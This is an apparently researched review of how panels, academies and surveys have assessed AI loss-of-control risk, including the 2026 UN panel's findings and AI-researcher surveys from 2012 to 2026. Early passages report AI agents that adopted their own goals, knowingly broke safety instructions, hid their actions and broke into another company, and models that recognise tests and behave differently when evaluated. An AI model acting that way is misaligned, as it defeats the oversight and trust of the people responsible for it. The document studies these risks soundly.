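In a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His other team had set out the same three conditions in February.

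The panel drew an immediate lesson, that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and a graver one, that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would prevent a repetition if poor security explains most of what happened. But if the training methods explain most of it, safeguards may stop working once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. The panel treated both lessons as true, and it did not take people's success in stopping these agents as assurance that they could stop more capable ones.

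The UN panel also defined loss of control more broadly than the February report had. Under the panel's definition, people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The February report used the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores instructions for a day until an engineer disconnects it could meet the panel's definition but not the February report's. The panel said that its brief does not predict severe loss of control, and that it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

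### Whether the authors were already convinced

Bengio has chaired both international assessments. He also signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and, while his team was preparing the 2026 edition, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A sceptic might reasonably ask whether someone who campaigns for restrictions on AI should chair an assessment of its risks. Hinton, Russell and Yao, who signed the same 2025 call, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and several of its writers work at organisations close to the AI safety community, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

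Bengio's team also included prominent critics. Narayanan was a senior adviser on all three editions, and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with him, helped write both full editions. Alondra Nelson, who had complained in *Science* that companies were defining AI safety on their own terms, advised on all three. Dietterich, who sat on the 2009 AAAI panel and later wrote that loss of control was a small and distant risk, also advised on all three. LeCun is not among the named contributors, though Meta, his employer until late 2025, reviewed both full editions.

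The text also reads like the work of people who disagreed. A group of campaigners would be unlikely to write that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, or that the mathematical models rest on unrealistic assumptions. The choice of authors probably influenced which subjects got a section more than it influenced the conclusions.

The two assessments are not independent, however. At least five of the UN panel's forty members, including Bengio, had written, advised on or reviewed an edition of the International AI Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, who represented the UN on that report's advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

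### The academies

The academies have played a small part in the international assessments. The Royal Society reviewed both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences reviewed the second. Yi Zeng, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was China's nominee for the 2024 and 2025 advisory panels. Neither the reviews nor Zeng's membership meant that an academy endorsed the assessments.

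In their own work, academies have mostly kept to subjects in which they have long experience. The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2024) is about how AI changes scientific research, including whether other scientists can reproduce results that depend on it. The society's 2017 report was similarly cautious, covering only narrow systems and the next ten years.

The US National Academies came closer to addressing catastrophic risk in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which assessed whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee found that existing tools could design simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. It could be this definite because biologists know the steps involved in making a virus and could compare each one with what the tools did. The committee was also assessing a danger that comes from people misusing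 AI, so it did not have to decide whether an AI might develop harmful goals of its own.

The Vatican's most explicit text on the risk, the note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), came from its offices for doctrine and for culture rather than from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. It mentions some AI researchers' concern that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and says that this danger "demands serious attention". This endorsement rests on religious and moral authority, and it concerns weapons that people choose to build.

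### AAAI and Stanford return to the subject

In March 2025, AAAI published a report by a new presidential panel on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, who had signed the 2015 open letter, led the panel. Its 24 other members included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, and Russell, who had not been on it. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman had published only an interim summary, which did not give the panel's reasons. The full 2025 report has seventeen chapters, including one on ethics and safety and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

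The panel also surveyed the research community, and 475 people answered. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But about 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until researchers could make AGI fully safe and controllable.

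The answer about scaling resembles the reassurance of 2009 but is narrower. Someone can believe that larger models alone will not reach human-level ability and still expect another method to reach it soon. Bengio's team noted in 2026 that most recent gains had come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. So even if the respondents were right about scaling, anyone reassured by their answer may have been wrong about the speed of progress. The percentages describe only the people who chose to reply, not AAAI's whole membership.

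The safety chapter shows a larger change from 2009, when the earlier panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The 2025 panel wrote that rapid progress had made AI's ethical and safety risks more urgent, and that the field lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with them. The panel consisted of leaders of the profession, but its assessment does not make extinction an official concern of AAAI.

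Stanford's hundred-year study had changed its position less by its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). Michael Littman, who had dismissed a machine takeover as science fiction in 2015, chaired the panel. The panel named four pressing dangers: treating AI as a cure for every problem, relying on statistics to deliver justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. Loss of control, which the 2016 panel had left for later panels, was not among them. The report appeared fourteen months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a system that could converse on almost any subject.

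### The comparison with climate science

People who favour a scientific panel on AI often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The approval process is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but governments find it hard to dispute a summary they have approved.

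Neither AI assessment works this way, so their writers have more freedom and governments have less reason to feel bound by the result. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. A panel that loses either scientific or political support loses its authority. The United States was absent from one body's nominations and voted against the other body, which suggests that AI assessments have less political support than scientific support.

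The evidence differs even more than the procedure. Climate scientists have long temperature records, a physical theory of why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and models they can test against past decades. The IPCC can therefore define its terms numerically, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The International AI Safety Report gives no such definition when it calls a risk "modest-likelihood", and could not honestly give one without an agreed method for estimating the probability.

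Experts can still learn something about an event that has never happened. In 1975, when no large commercial reactor had melted down, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a meltdown by working out which pumps, valves and human actions would have to fail together, and how often each one failed. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak and operator mistakes, the kinds of failure the study had identified as important.

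The three conditions for loss of control are a first step towards the same kind of analysis. An assessment can establish whether a system has a particular ability, whether it has ever used that ability against instructions, and what access its owner has given it. If one of the conditions is clearly missing, active loss of control should not happen yet. This let Bengio's team draw a fairly definite conclusion about the systems of 2025 while leaving the long-term probability open.

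But the engineers of 1975 knew how often valves failed, and a valve does not behave differently during an inspection. The 2026 edition reports that AI models now regularly recognise tests, so their good behaviour in an evaluation may not show how they will behave elsewhere. Nobody has comparable rates for the three conditions, which are unlikely to be independent because a more capable system is also better at hiding a bad goal and at gaining access its owner did not intend.

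Both AI panels describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may get it too late. The dilemma is real, but it does not determine how much a government should spend or what it should forbid, and it could apply to almost any imagined disaster. The interim edition went slightly further, concluding that the precautionary principle called for urgent spending on understanding and addressing the risks of AI, although its writers had promised not to recommend policies.

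Findings about what AI cannot do also go out of date much faster than findings about the climate. Work on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced results for o3 that included a breakthrough on a reasoning test, which Bengio had thought was out of reach. He had to add a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. The evidence in the 2026 edition stops in December 2025. That edition reported in February that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but by September the UN panel was analysing a case in which agents under test had broken into another company. The IPCC takes five to seven years over each cycle of reports, while the UN panel reports annually, with its next report due in May 2027, and plans to add briefs on fast-moving subjects.

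## What surveys of AI researchers have found, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, several groups have used anonymous surveys to ask AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is. These surveys reach far more people than open letters and panels, which record what prominent researchers were willing to endorse publicly. Respondents were more worried than the field's public statements of the mid-2010s would suggest. Their answers also depended heavily on whom the surveyors asked and how they phrased the question.

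### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Between November 2012 and May 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents when such a machine would exist, then asked them to assume that it would exist and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

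| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for an even chance of such a machine | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
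| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that "the experts" put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that the two had organised or hosted, and those people were much more worried than the others. The Greek association and the most-cited authors, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 6 and 8 per cent respectively, are a better guide to what mainstream AI researchers thought in 2013. Those figures are also uncertain. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so a single answer of 100 per cent would have raised their average by about three points.

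Still, 8 per cent is surprisingly high for senior people in a field that mostly dismissed the subject in public. Müller and Bostrom recount a precedent from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial.

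Some people refused on principle to take part in the new survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 other non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to find out whether they felt the same way. Only three then answered the survey. Two of them belonged to the most-cited group and expected advanced AI sooner than their colleagues did, but two answers are too few to show what the 71 who had not replied thought.

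### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who thought the alarm over superintelligence was misplaced, ran his own poll in March 2016. AAAI sent it for him to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work, and 80 (41 per cent) replied. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never.

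Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted people who had answered "more than 25 years" as seeing no threat, because he considered 25 years the limit of what anyone can foresee.

One of those people was Stuart Russell. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. They pointed out that a person can expect superintelligence in forty years and be very worried about it, as people worry about climate change. They noted that Bostrom himself thought the dates in his survey were probably too early. The two polls were also consistent, since most of the researchers Müller and Bostrom asked gave dates more than 25 years away.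 Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the central point, because a question about timing can't measure fear, but they were less careful with their own evidence. Their claim that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome describes about fifteen people. It also combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe", although a future that is somewhat worse on balance does not threaten humanity's survival.

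In a response on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk "based on data", and said his critics agreed.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Better data came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. Its surveys go to all researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, or to a random sample of them. This avoids the main weakness of the 2013 survey, because the surveyors do not pick people who already know them. The first survey ran in 2016 and was published in 2017, with Dafoe as a co-author. Critch and Krueger report that it went to 1,634 researchers.

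The surveys define high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, the worst of which is now "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to conference authors in 2019. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the latest results, set out most of the figures for all four years:

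| Year | Whose authors | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" | Want more priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 2019 | Two conferences | 524 of 2,652 | 20% | 20% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 of about 4,300 | 17% | 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 70% |

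In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 per cent of respondents said people's concerns about future AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research. Respondents split almost evenly on whether faster or slower AI progress would make them feel better about humanity's future.

AI Impacts also showed the researchers it surveyed Russell's argument that a machine optimising a badly chosen objective gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14 per cent said it was unimportant or not real. But 69 per cent thought that working on it now was no more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Dietterich and Horvitz had taken a similar position in 2015.

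The researchers were much less sceptical of an intelligence explosion than AAAI's panel had been in 2009. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question describes faster progress in general and does not mention losing control, so a person could agree with it without being worried.

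Other surveys used looser questions. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36 per cent of the 327 respondents agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The respondents were about 5 per cent of those eligible. Some people call a 1 per cent chance plausible and others do not, so the result is hard to compare with a probability.

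### Why a median of 5 per cent is not agreement on 5 per cent

Newspapers often report that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. That figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Researchers can disagree widely and still have a median of 5 per cent. If five of them answer 0, 1, 5, 30 and 80 per cent, their median is 5 and their mean is about 23.

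Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the first version of the 2023 survey results, that 42 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes less than a 5 per cent chance, while 38 per cent gave them at least 10 per cent. One in ten gave them at least 25 per cent. The median was 5 per cent both on this question and on a separate one about extinction, but the mean on the extinction question was 16 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. Prominent individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review, lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9 per cent.

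Most respondents were uncertain. Nearly two-thirds gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, almost half put the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent or more.

### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in a few words:

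| What might cause it | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first. Losing control of an AI system is only one way AI advances could cause human extinction; they could also help somebody make a weapon, for instance. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. The gap between the means is too large to plausibly come from chance differences between the groups who got each question. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

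The doubling of the median overstates the difference between the answers to the two questions. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10. The share of respondents who answered 10 or more was 47 per cent on the first question and 51 per cent on the second, and that small difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

Wording matters even more for dates. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The answers also depended on whether AI Impacts named a probability and asked for a year, or named a year and asked for a probability. The first method put human-level machines 17 years away and the second put them 34 years away. A survey that used only one of these methods would have made its estimate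 look far more certain than was justified.

### The people who did not reply

Of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, 15 per cent replied. If 38 per cent of those who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and q per cent of those who did not reply would have said the same, the percentage for all invited researchers is 0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × q.

If the researchers who did not reply were just as worried as those who did, the figure for everyone surveyed is also 38 per cent. If they were half as likely to give such an answer (19 per cent), the overall figure is 22 per cent. If none of them would have given it, the figure is 6 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 91 per cent. The replies alone therefore settle very little, because the overall figure depends on how much the majority who did not reply differed from those who did.

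The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance is even less certain. Among respondents, 58 per cent did, but if fewer than 49 per cent of non-respondents did, there would be no majority overall. Non-respondents would only have to be a little less worried than respondents, which seems quite possible.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias in who replied by offering everyone $50 and saying only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. They also compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. People who worked in industry, women and highly cited researchers were all less likely to reply, but these traits had little relation to people's answers, except that women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts did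 not dominate the survey.

These checks make a large bias unlikely, though they compare people's careers and not their opinions. The invitation also linked to the earlier surveys, which had become well known, so recipients could find out what the questions would be about. Grace's group had support from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk. That support is a reason to want a similar survey from another group, though it does not make the answers false.

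A self-selected audience can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer to a version of the extinction question was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure. The organisers had altered the question slightly and asked it more than two years after the researchers' survey, but most of the gap must come from who goes to such talks.

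### New panels in 2025 and 2026

AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". Apart from AAAI's own survey, much of the new work since then has come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things. The institute had already run a forecasting tournament in 2022, where it asked participants for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at predicting other events, said 0.38 per cent.

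Neither group's record settles that disagreement. Superforecasters are better at forecasting in general, but their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years. AI experts know the technology but have no special forecasting record. The institute also found that ordinary college graduates' answers could differ by a factor of almost a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events, and nobody has shown that experts are immune to this effect.

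In 2025 the institute began repeatedly surveying a panel of computer scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the panel as a way to find out what these groups believe about AI and why. Surveying the same people each time solves a problem with the AI Impacts series, in which each survey reaches a new set of researchers.

The panel has also had a problem with wording. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute had reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter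 of the panel to call it rapid. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

In April and May 2026 the panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed that this would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These dates are about as late as AI Impacts' 2023 forecast, although the panel's milestone leaves out physical work.

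### Forecasts about mathematics and what happened

Most of these forecasts can't be checked yet, but those about mathematics can. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing so by about 2050, 27 years later.

Three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed, also produced with the help of AI. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

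Whether the first result strictly meets the survey's condition depends on a dispute over credit. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a human idea. Whether the Riemann hypothesis result meets the condition depends on how much people contributed. However these questions are settled, the forecast was wrong by more than two decades.

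The respondents had also expected AI to be able to routinely prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years, by about 2045. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house five years before that. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The survey's milestone included thinking up the theorems as well as proving them, and OpenAI had supplied the problems, so the milestone has been only partly met, though about nineteen years early.

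A forecast of even odds by 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early result would not prove much. But the same pattern appears in programming. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one recent set soon after the survey closed, though the institute notes that later sets may be harder.

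Researchers have not always erred in this direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. The errors about mathematics do weaken the kind of reassurance Etzioni offered, which treats anything more than 25 years away as beyond the horizon. They do not show whether 5 per cent is too low or too high for extinction. If anything, they are a reason to trust that estimate less, since AI researchers ought to know the pace of AI research better than any other part of the question.

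### Whether familiarity with the arguments predicts concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field reports that many of the 111 AI experts he surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's claim that very different goals call for the same means. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

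The 2023 AI Impacts survey also found more concern among researchers who had thought more about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, but two of its published figures conflict. Grace and colleagues report that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, against 34 per cent of those who had thought little. They also report a median of 5 per cent for the first group on the same question, but if 71 per cent answered above 10, the median must be above 10 too. The safer comparison is on the direct question about extinction, where the gap was smaller, with medians of 9 per cent for people who had thought more and 5 per cent for people who had thought less.

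Familiarity seems to go with concern, but it may not cause it. Researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than those who find the idea silly. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own result. Separating the two explanations would require giving the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and comparing them with the rest some months later. Familiarity doesn't guarantee concern either, since LeCun knows the arguments well and rejects them.

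### What changed after 2016

Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe have hardly changed. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023, and the lower figure in 2019 looks more like a difference between surveys than a trend. The public warnings of 2023 do not seem to have made the field as a whole more afraid. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 per cent in the summer of 2022 to 9 per cent in October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction.

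Two other answers did change. The median probability given to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 per cent, and the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 to 70 per cent. That rise is too large to be sampling error, even though only 167 people answered the question in 2016. Nearly all of it had happened by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, so it fits better with the slow spread of safety work through laboratories and conferences than with the alarm that followed.

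The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain this. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, and researchers who had published at the two original conferences answered much like the others. The field's enormous growth between 2016 and 2023 is a harder problem, because it means the surveys cannot show whether researchers changed their minds or new ones arrived with different views. There is some sign that new researchers arrived with different views. In 2023, 48 per cent of respondents who had worked in their area for at least twenty years gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.
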